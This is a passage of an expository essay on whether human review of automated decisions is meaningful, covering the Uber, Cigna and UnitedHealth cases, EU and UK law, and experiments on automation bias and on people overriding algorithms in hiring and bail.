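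Uber's system temporarily suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. The regulator also found that computers had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Uber says it never automated permanent removals, according to a Reuters report on CNA, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It argues that the fine is disproportionate because suspensions were usually brief and it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It also says it stopped the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the removals for low ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

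Uber has appealed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, so neither the fine nor the disputed findings are final. But the temporary suspensions matter regardless of the dispute over removals. Uber says that people reviewed cases before any permanent closure for suspected fraud, but by then the software had already stopped the driver from working. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next". Until a person reviewed the case, the software alone decided whether the driver could work, and even a careful review a week later could not restore the lost week.

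### Explaining the decision that was actually made

An explanation is useful only if it describes what produced the decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, reports that her credit score was good. Telling her the score therefore couldn't have helped her understand the refusal.

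An Austrian court had already held that Dun & Bradstreet owed her meaningful information, and another court asked the CJEU what the firm had to do in practice. The CJEU answered in February 2025 that an organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), one suitable way to do this is to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

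Suppose a credit agency tells a customer she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. She can check the six-month figure and have it corrected if it is wrong. She can also object that a recent move is weak evidence of whether someone will pay a €10 phone bill. She could have done neither if the agency had told her only that the factors "may include payment history and address data".

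This duty resembles the test of reasons but is weaker in one respect. The phone company can meet it by passing on an explanation that nobody there has thought about, in which case the customer would understand the decision to turn her away better than the company does.

The CJEU dealt with trade secrets much as the Amsterdam judges had. A firm that wants to keep something secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which will weigh the firm's interests against the customer's. National law can't impose a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access. These rules make a refusal like SCHUFA's harder to sustain, although a customer may have to go to court before anyone looks at what the firm is withholding.

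### British law and proposals for EU reform

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind British courts because it came after Brexit, but asking how far a decision relies on profiling is much like asking whether a lender draws strongly on a score.

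The phrase writes into law an idea regulators already used. Metikoš cites European guidelines that require human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The ICO has long asked for the same authority and competence in its guidance on AI. It also expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation against other information instead of applying it routinely. Rijo reports that the Dutch regulator stressed in draft guidance in 2025 that reviewers need real authority to overrule the system. Michael McDonald might have failed this requirement at the National Endowment for the Humanities, because DOGE rejected his objections.

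The British Act also makes it matter less whether a human's approval counts. It lifts the general prohibition on solely automated decisions, except for those that use sensitive data such as health records or ethnic origin. An employer whose recruiters approve a ranking without thinking isn't necessarily breaking the law, but it must tell applicants about the automated decision and let them respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Many of the employers the ICO spoke to wrongly believed that their staff were making the decisions, and employers who believe this probably won't offer these safeguards.

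The Act sets no minimum time per case and no expected rate of disagreement with the system. That is sensible, since some decisions may need only a few seconds of review and others more than an hour. But without such thresholds, an organisation can't prove meaningful involvement just by naming a reviewer.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. It wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it instead. Lenders could then defend automatic refusals more easily. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law, and in August 2026 a Reuters report carried by CNA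 still described the existing ban as the rule in force. The proposed wording left "solely automated" undefined, so courts would still have had to decide when a human approval counts.

### Cigna's doctors and PxDx

American disputes over health insurance raise the same question under different laws. In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported on the insurer Cigna for ProPublica, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's PxDx system compares the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination isn't on Cigna's list of acceptable ones, the system marks the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signs off on refusals in batches. Company documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former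 Cigna doctor told the reporters that rejecting 50 claims took about ten seconds.

Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, that it simply sorts claims by their codes and is not AI, and that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. The last point is true, but a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay for a test they have already had.

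Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let central claims continue. The insurance plan left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. The judge thought the patients had plausibly alleged that Cigna was reading this wording too broadly if the doctors only signed off on what PxDx had marked. He did not find that this had happened, because at this stage an American court asks whether the claims would be legally valid if the alleged facts were true.

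Cigna could make a better argument than saying its doctors considered each claim. It could say that medical judgment went into the list of acceptable combinations, and that applying the list takes only effort. If a panel of doctors agreed that a certain blood test is pointless for a certain diagnosis, another doctor doesn't need to work this out 50 times a day. But somebody also has to judge whether the rule fits the patient, whose doctor may have ordered the test because of symptoms that don't appear in the diagnosis code.

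### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth is the largest American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long each older patient would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota, alleging that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment against the advice of the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care but doesn't make coverage decisions. The company said it bases those decisions on the official Medicare criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

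As part of its evidence, the complaint says that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. That figure covers only appealed denials, so it isn't the tool's error rate, although press reports often presented it that way. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with nothing known about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, but many who were wrongly cut off may have been too ill to try.

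Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length predicted by the nH Predict algorithm. If this target applied to each patient, someone with a predicted stay of 20 days could stay only about five hours longer. If it applied to an employee's average, she could keep one patient longer only by discharging others early. In either case, she could have disagreed with the algorithm in principle, but her employer measured her by how closely she followed it.

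In February 2025 the Minnesota judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the families continue with those for breach of contract and bad faith. The plan documents described clinical staff and doctors making coverage decisions and didn't mention AI. As in the Cigna case, the judge hadn't yet decided whether the allegations were true.

The insurers' own documents gave medical staff a role, and the patients in these lawsuits say they didn't get what those documents described. Their claims don't depend on a general right to a human decision. An insurer could avoid this kind of claim by rewriting its plans to say that software makes the decisions, though its customers might not like that and some states restrict the practice.

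### The arithmetic of review

The average time that a reviewer has for each case depends on the caseload and the number of staff. If there are *N* cases, each needs *t* hours, and each reviewer has *H* hours available, the organisation needs

*N·t / H*

reviewers. Cigna's 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each come to 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. A doctor who works eight hours a day for 40 days has 320 hours, so a single doctor could have signed all of them in under a third of her working time. At five minutes per claim, the same refusals would take 25,000 hours and occupy 78 doctors. The gap is too large to close by asking the existing doctors to be more conscientious.

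An average of 1.2 seconds per claim could mean that the doctors spent 0.2 seconds on 99 claims out of every 100 and about 100 seconds on the last. That would be more reasonable than spending 1.2 seconds on every claim, if they had a good way of picking out the one that needed attention. But nobody could pick it out by looking at each claim for 0.2 seconds, so the software would have to pick it out too.

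Reading a sample takes less time. Spending five minutes on one refusal in 20, chosen at random, would have taken 1,250 hours, or the work of about four doctors. They could have found out whether PxDx was regularly refusing a test that some patients needed, and changed the list. This would help considerably in meeting the test of responsiveness. It wouldn't give each patient an individual medical decision, so it might not satisfy a contract that promises one.

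A very short review time can show that nobody considered the case, but a long one doesn't guarantee a real decision. Uber's reviewers may have spent an hour on each driver, but the appeal court still had no evidence that they could reach a different answer from the software. The UnitedHealth staff might have known their patients well and still followed the estimate because of the target.

### The moral crumple zone

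The reviewer can be blamed for a decision she had little chance to influence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

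One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light indicated that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Operators made mistakes partly because of this, and they received much of the blame. Although they were formally in control of the plant, its designers had decided what information they could see.

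Approving a score or a batch of refusals can put someone in a similar position. Walton's recruiter, who takes the blame for a ranking whose standard she never set, is an office example. A doctor who signs 50 refusals at a time would be another if a patient came to harm and the insurer said a qualified physician had made the decision. Her signature would correctly show that she was responsible, but it would be poor evidence that she had considered the patient.

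So far, though, the cases in this section haven't ended that way. The Dutch regulator fined Uber, not the staff in Krakow, and the patients sued the insurers. The GDPR helps here because it places its main duties on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Elish's examples are mostly accidents in which one identifiable person was at the controls and the public wanted to know what that person had done. People rarely trace a refused loan or an unpaid claim to the individual reviewer. Even in Birmingham, where there was a public scandal, the police watchdog is investigating senior officers as well as the member of staff.

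In most of these cases, companies used the reviewer to answer the charge that software had made the decision. Uber cited its risk team as evidence that people had decided, and doctors had approved Cigna's refusals. This defence can work even if the reviewer takes no personal blame. If a court accepts that the reviewer made the decision, the rules on automated decisions no longer apply, and the company may never have to explain what the software did.

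Some reviewers share responsibility for approving decisions they haven't reviewed. A doctor who clicks through 50 refusals in ten seconds knows that she isn't reading them. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she hasn't been misled by an indicator light. She may have an unreasonable workload, and her employer is more responsible for that than she is, but she can refuse to sign that she has reviewed a claim when she hasn't.

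## Experiments on how far people follow AI advice

The Amsterdam judges wanted to know whether Uber's reviewers ever departed from the software, but they couldn't know how often the reviewers should have, because nobody had a list of its errors. Experimenters can plant the errors themselves, so they know which advice is wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that did this, with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at puzzles.

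### Puzzles with a doctored chatbot

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first thought. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes a little thought. In a similar puzzle, a pen and a notebook cost €1.10 together, and the notebook costs a euro more than the pen. How much is the pen? The right answer is five cents. Ten cents comes to mind first, but then the notebook alone would cost €1.10.

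In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) next to each puzzle. Those with ChatGPT could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers. Whenever someone asked about the puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

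People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, which is about 25 points above and 14 points below the score of people working alone. (Shaw and Nave give the loss as 15 points in their summary of this experiment.) People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong, so they noticed only a few of the errors.

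The chatbot also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who had it rated their confidence at 77 on average, against 65 for those who worked alone. Some of this twelve-point increase was justified, because their accuracy over all the puzzles was about five points higher. But confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more of the wrong answers.

### What the 80% figure measures

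A wrong chatbot misled people on far fewer than 80% of puzzles. Out of 100 puzzles with a wrong chatbot, people consulted it on about 53 and adopted its answer on about 42. They got about 68 wrong, compared with about 54 for people working alone, so the chatbot added about 14 errors, a third of the 42. Its wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of by themselves, so many of the others who adopted it would probably have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

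Shaw and Nave call uncritical acceptance of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone uses a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps reasoning. Their distinction resembles the one between delegating judgment and delegating effort, but it isn't the same. The experimenters had fixed both the question and the standard of success, so solving the puzzle counted as effort, not judgment. People gave up checking the result, and checking matters most for the test of responsiveness.

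They also infer surrender from people's answers. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, adopting its answer counts as surrender (73% of cases across the three experiments) and overruling it with the right answer counts as offloading (20%). In the other 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Someone who thought carefully about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people adopt the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". Answers and confidence ratings can't show whether people recognised it, though Nave may be right.

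### Money and feedback

The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they were paid for accuracy. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents for each right answer, plus a ticket in a $20 lottery, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. They also followed its right answers slightly more often. So they had got better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just trusting it less.

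Even so, the wrong advice harmed them at least as much. Each participant also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, which shows how well they could do alone.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot wrong | Cost of the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% right | 30.7% right | 12 points |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% right | 45.5% right | 19 points |

The reward and feedback made people better at the puzzles with or without the chatbot. But when the chatbot was wrong, people still did much worse than they could have done by ignoring it.

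It isn't clear whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people got both. This matters to employers because they can pay for accuracy but often can't provide feedback. A recruiter who rejects 290 applicants, for example, never finds out how they would have done in the job.

People who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to accept wrong advice from AI, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept it. In an organisation, the staff who are keenest to use a tool may therefore also be the least likely to catch its mistakes.

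### When it makes sense to defer

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is statistically better than oneself can be the best thing to do. Their own results can be used to work out when. If the chatbot is right with probability *q*, and people go on consulting and following it as they did in the first experiment, the percentage of puzzles they get right is

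*71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) = 31.5 + 39.5q*

With the chatbot, people would get more puzzles right than the 45.8% they managed alone whenever its accuracy, *q*, is above about 0.36, so a chatbot that is wrong more often than right could still have helped them on average. If it were right 90% of the time, they would get 67% of the puzzles right, but copying every answer would get them 90%, so by this measure people defer too little to a good chatbot.

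So a high rate of agreement with an AI system doesn't show that its users are doing badly. But the accuracy of the person who copies everything depends entirely on *q*. If the supplier changed the model and *q* fell to 0.3, she would get 30% right, but she would feel just as confident and have no way of noticing the drop.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

People may take more care over work they are trained to do than over puzzles. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, and a sample with fewer can produce a falsely reassuring result.

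Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest, none of which the researchers had planted.

The experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI. When they had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But being on the correct side of the 25% line matters more than being close. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert switched from the correct side to the wrong side in agreement with the system, compared with 29 switches in the other direction that also agreed with it.

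Those 38 cases are about 7% of the total, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the system was right, so it isn't comparable with the 80% in the puzzle experiment, which is a share of only the wrong answers people looked at. If the system had been on the wrong side of the line in, say, 140 of the 560 cases, the same 38 errors would be 27% of its mistakes.

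The true effect could also be smaller than 7%. Every expert did the second round with AI, so no group judged the images again two weeks later without it. People's estimates vary from one day to the next, and an expert who said 27% the first time might have said 23% the second time even without AI.

Most of the experts' deference was partial. On average, the final estimate gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own earlier figure and 0.44 to the system's. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the system's estimate of 40% would tend to end up near 30%. This is a sensible way to treat a second opinion, and it helps explain why the average error fell. But if her first estimate was right, it would also move her to the wrong side of the 25% line, even though she never accepted the system's figure.

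### Time pressure

The evidence on whether time pressure makes people follow AI more is mixed. The pathologists made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. AI advice overturned 19 correct judgments with the countdown and 19 without it, though with so few cases the identical counts may be a coincidence. The resulting errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth instead of 19, and the pathologists generally moved further toward the AI's figure.

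In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people had either 30 seconds for each puzzle or as long as they liked. Hurried people did much worse on their own, but when they asked the chatbot and its advice was wrong, they weren't reliably more likely to follow it (72% did, against 75% of people with no time limit). When Shaw and Nave pooled their three experiments, time pressure increased how often people followed a wrong answer relative to how often they corrected it. Much of that increase came about because fewer of the people who rejected the chatbot's answer found the right one in time.

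Earlier studies disagree as well. Rosbach and colleagues cite one from 2008 in which people relied more on automation when short of time, and one from 2022 in which they relied on it less. The disagreement may partly be due to how long it takes to get the advice. The pathologists had the system's figure in front of them, while people doing the puzzles had to type a question and read the reply before the clock ran out. Most workplace scores and rankings are more like the pathologists' figure. None of these experiments tested a time limit close to the 1.2 seconds per claim that Cigna's doctors averaged, which is too short to do anything except agree.

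### Physicians with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half were offered recommendations without errors, while the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

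Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That difference is averaged over six cases, only three of which contained errors, so if the other three were unaffected, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 28 points per affected case.

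All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial shows that such training doesn't fully protect people from bad AI advice, but without an untrained comparison group it can't show whether the training helped. Short courses may even do harm. The consulting firm BCG reported that in its 2023 experiment, people who used GPT-4 on a business problem that was beyond it did 23% worse than people without it. McGlauflin (2023) reported in *Fortune* that performance fell further among those who had first had half an hour of training, because it made them overconfident.

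*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, tested warnings about particular answers. In it, 72 physicians used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic light showing how reliable its answer in each case was likely to be. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14. The traffic light was based on ratings by three other language models, so these physicians were still partly relying on AI to judge when to trust AI. This can work well, but it can fail when all the models make the same mistake.

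Physicians can also follow AI advice too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning (2024)* reports an earlier trial in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model alone did better than physicians with or without it. This is consistent with physicians following AI too much in other cases, because people who can't tell good advice from bad are likely to accept some errors and ignore some right answers.

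### Managers forecasting a share price

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano et al., 2025) describes an experiment with an unaltered chatbot. Nearly 300 managers and executives looked at the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and predicted what it would be in a month. Half could then question ChatGPT, while the other half discussed the share with their peers. The researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen so much, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025).

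Parra-Moyano and colleagues report that managers who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Managers who instead talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds because everyone forecast the same price on the same day. However many managers took part, the experiment tested the two methods against a single event. If Nvidia's shares had soared that month, the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate. The changes in optimism and confidence are better evidence because they don't depend on what the share price did. They also suggest that, at work, a chatbot may replace a conversation with a colleague, who is more likely to have a different opinion and to say so. The puzzle experiments couldn't suggest this because people in them either had a chatbot or worked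 alone.

### Why an employer might prefer a worse AI

A more reliable AI would reduce the errors behind the problems described so far, but it would also give people less reason to inform themselves, as the earlier hiring example showed. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies this effect by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of authority. Here the employer is the principal, the recruiter is the agent, and the AI is used on the employer's behalf, whereas in the earlier example the recruiter was the principal and the ranking was the agent.

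Suppose the recruiter has the final say. With probability *e* she learns enough to choose for herself, and she picks her own favourite. That candidate is worth *αB* to the employer, where *B* is the value of the employer's favourite and *α* is at most 1. If she doesn't learn enough, she takes the AI's suggestion. The AI identifies the employer's favourite with probability *E* and otherwise suggests nobody, in which case no one gets the job. The employer can therefore expect

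*e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B*

If *e* stayed the same, a better AI would always be good for the employer. But the recruiter decides how hard to work, and her effort depends on *E*. Her own favourite is worth *b* to her and the AI's candidate is worth *βb*, where *β* is also at most 1. If she makes no effort, she can still expect *Eβb* from the AI. So informing herself gains her only

*(1 − Eβ)·b*

and this shrinks as the AI improves. She stops making an effort at the point where a little more would cost her more than it gains. Using one of the paper's simple assumptions about the cost of effort, and setting *b* at 1, she informs herself in a fraction *1 − Eβ* of cases.

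If *α* is 0.8 and *β* is 1, the recruiter is as happy with the AI's candidate as with her own. These numbers are invented to show the pattern.

| How often the AI finds someone (*E*) | How often the recruiter informs herself (*e*) | What the employer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0.80*B* |
| 40% | 60% | 0.64*B* |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80*B* |
| 95% | 5% | 0.94*B* |

With an AI that works 40% of the time, the recruiter chooses for herself in 60% of cases, which contributes 0.48*B*. The AI finds someone in 40% of the remaining cases, which contributes another 0.16*B*. In the other 24% of cases, neither of them finds anyone. The employer would have been better off without the AI, and benefits from having one only when *E* is above 0.8.

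An employer in this position could keep the recruiter working by deliberately using an AI that is less reliable or whose suggestions she dislikes. If the AI's candidates were worth half as much to her as her own, she would inform herself in 80% of cases, and with *E* still at 40% the employer could expect 0.72*B*. Athey and colleagues call a system biased for this purpose "antagonistic AI", and say it benefits the employer only if the bias hurts the recruiter sufficiently more than it hurts the employer.

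A better AI can leave the employer worse off when it is good enough that people put in less effort but not good enough to do without them. If people's effort hardly responds to the AI's quality, or if their aims are far enough from the employer's, the employer always gains from a better system. If the AI is good enough to do without people, the employer should let it decide.

The example also assumes, generously, that a recruiter without AI would inform herself about every case. A recruiter who only has time to assess a tenth of the applicants has much less effort to withdraw. On the other hand, the AI in this basic model never misleads anyone, because it suggests nobody when it can't identify the right candidate, whereas the chatbot in the puzzle experiments always gave an answer. If an AI confidently suggests someone when it should suggest nobody, an inattentive recruiter will hire the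 wrong person, which may be worse than hiring nobody.

There is some evidence for the effect on effort. In a 2022 field experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés each, and varied the quality of the AI recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort, followed its recommendations more readily, and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. The experiment predates ChatGPT and used simpler tools than today's. But recruiters made less effort when the AI was better, and AI has since improved, so there is little reason to think that the problem has gone away.

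### Delegating a moral choice

Most of these experiments had a right answer, and people delegated the work of finding it. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave people a choice that calls for judgment. Participants could direct a $5 donation to a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or a $7 donation to vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both protect young children from life-threatening conditions, and no calculation can determine how much weight to give the number of children helped. Participants could also let someone or something else choose.

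In the first study, with 800 participants who were mostly students, 17% delegated the choice when they could give it to an AI, and 6.75% when they could give it to another participant. In the second study, which used broader samples in Germany and the United States, the rates were 27.8% for AI and 18.3% for people. Most people kept the choice, but they were more willing to give it to an AI than to a person, even though they didn't know how the AI had been trained or how it would decide. This is surprising because people in earlier research usually said they didn't want machines making moral decisions.

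To look for an explanation, the second study made the choice hypothetical for some participants. For the others, one choice in ten led to a real donation. When the donation might be real, delegation to AI was higher (29.7% compared with 25.9%) and delegation to people was lower (15.9% compared with 20.7%). People also rated AI's ability to make such decisions higher when they could hand it a real decision (2.81 on a five-point scale) than when the decision was hypothetical (2.63). People who could delegate only to another person showed no such difference.

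Hüholt and Szech interpret this to mean that people want to be rid of the responsibility and justify handing it over by persuading themselves that the AI is competent. The pattern fits this interpretation, but the difference in ratings is small. The reasons people gave in the first study also suggest a different motive. Of those who delegated to AI, 44% said it would make a better decision, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. These answers don't rule out self-deception, since people who had talked themselves into trusting the AI would sincerely say that it would decide better.

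Unlike the participants in the die experiments, who used AI to cheat for money, these people could gain only relief from choosing. A manager deciding which of two departments loses staff could want the same relief. If she asks a chatbot and then believes it was the better judge, she has delegated a judgment, though she may think she was only being careful.

### From the laboratory to the office

The error rates in these experiments probably overstate the risk at work in some ways. An office would probably soon stop using a system that gave wrong answers half the time, each chosen because people find it tempting. If only one in 20 of a tool's recommendations is wrong and staff accept 80% of the wrong ones, they accept a wrong recommendation in 4% of cases. People in the puzzle experiments were also strangers doing a task that hardly mattered to them, with no colleagues to ask and no consequences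 for carelessness. Professionals who have to defend a decision to a patient or an applicant may check more carefully.

But frequent errors also make people more alert. Someone who notices the chatbot's mistake on the second puzzle will check the third more carefully, while a recruiter whose tool has been right for three months has little reason to keep checking. Experiments last about an hour and don't reproduce boredom or the pressure of other work. They also give people everything they need to find the mistake. Anyone can work out the price of the pen from the question, but a manager who reads only a summary of an interview can't tell what it left out. And 4% isn't small for a tool that screens 10,000 applicants, because it means 400 people, who may all be affected for the same reason, such as an unusual job title.

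The experiments also leave out the errors that matter most for authorship, which are errors in the standard itself. A wrong price or diagnosis is a mistake by a standard everyone accepts, so the researchers could count how often people missed it. But if a ranking of job applicants gives too much weight to unbroken employment, each score may be what the system was designed to produce, and the recruiter would have to notice that the standard was bad. Even in a test where the standard was never in doubt, people who were paid for accuracy and told immediately when they were wrong accepted more than half of the wrong answers they looked at.

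## Managers, judges and social workers who overrule an algorithm

When people accept too much bad advice from AI, encouraging them to overrule it more often helps only if they do so in the right cases. Three field studies examined people who overruled algorithms in hiring, bail and child protection. The algorithms were scoring systems from the 2010s, much simpler than today's language models, so the studies are better evidence of how people use their discretion than of how good AI is now.

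### When an override helps

An override is a person's decision to depart from a system's recommendation. Suppose an algorithm makes yes-or-no recommendations on 1,000 cases and is right in 850. A manager overrides 100 of them. If the algorithm was wrong in 40 of those, she corrects 40 mistakes but reverses 60 correct recommendations, leaving 830 correct decisions. If it was wrong in 60, she corrects 60 and reverses 40, and the number of correct decisions rises to 870.

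When there are only two possible answers, every override either fixes a mistake or creates one. If she makes *n* overrides and the algorithm was wrong in a fraction *w* of them, the number of right decisions changes by

*nw − n(1 − w) = n(2w − 1)*

which is positive only when *w* is above one half. Her overrides therefore help only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time in the cases she picks.

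The algorithm is wrong in 15% of all cases, so a manager who overrode 100 decisions at random would correct 15 and spoil 85. A manager who corrects 40 does far better than chance, but she spoils the other 60 and so still makes the results worse. The algorithm is wrong nearly three times as often in the cases she doubts as it is overall, so her doubts would be more useful for choosing which cases to investigate further than for choosing which to reverse.

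The rule also counts all mistakes equally. As with the lender's threshold, the cutoff changes when some mistakes are worse than others. If failing to visit a child in danger is nine times as bad as visiting a family unnecessarily, it is worth overruling a tool's advice against a visit when that advice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, but it is worth overruling its advice to visit only when that chance is above 90%.

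### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and how they would handle work situations. An algorithm then rated them green (the best), yellow or red. The firms' main problem was turnover. The median worker left after 99 days, and new staff spent their first several weeks in paid training.

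The firms introduced the test in some locations before others, which let the researchers estimate its effect. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Managers saw the ratings but could overrule them, and many did. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, or a green or yellow applicant for a red one. They compared 445 managers, adjusting for location and for the mix of applicants each manager faced. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (roughly ten percentage points) above the average hired people who stayed 6–7% less time.

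The managers who made more exceptions were not chosen at random, so other differences between managers could explain some of the pattern. The data also record hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned down the job would appear to have ignored the test. But the pattern held in pools with enough green applicants to fill every job, where this is less likely to have happened.

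A more direct comparison uses applicants whom managers passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed about 4% longer than those yellow hires, though the estimate is imprecise. The difference is clearer when managers hired red applicants as exceptions. Yellow applicants passed over for them stayed about 12% longer than the red hires, and green applicants about 14% longer.

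Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers, based on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires. The managers may have valued something other than long service or output, such as being pleasant to work with, but such qualities had less room to matter because the employees worked individually on a single repetitive task. The managers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

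### Judges who departed from a bail score

Hiring managers may have several aims, but the law often gives American bail judges only one. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, defined in the study as missing a court date or being arrested again. A tool scores these two risks from 1 to 6, using facts such as age and criminal record, and recommends release or detention.

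Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases and overrode the tool in 18% of them. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

A judge may override the algorithm because she thinks more people should go free, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. Only the disagreement about risk can show whether she predicts better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

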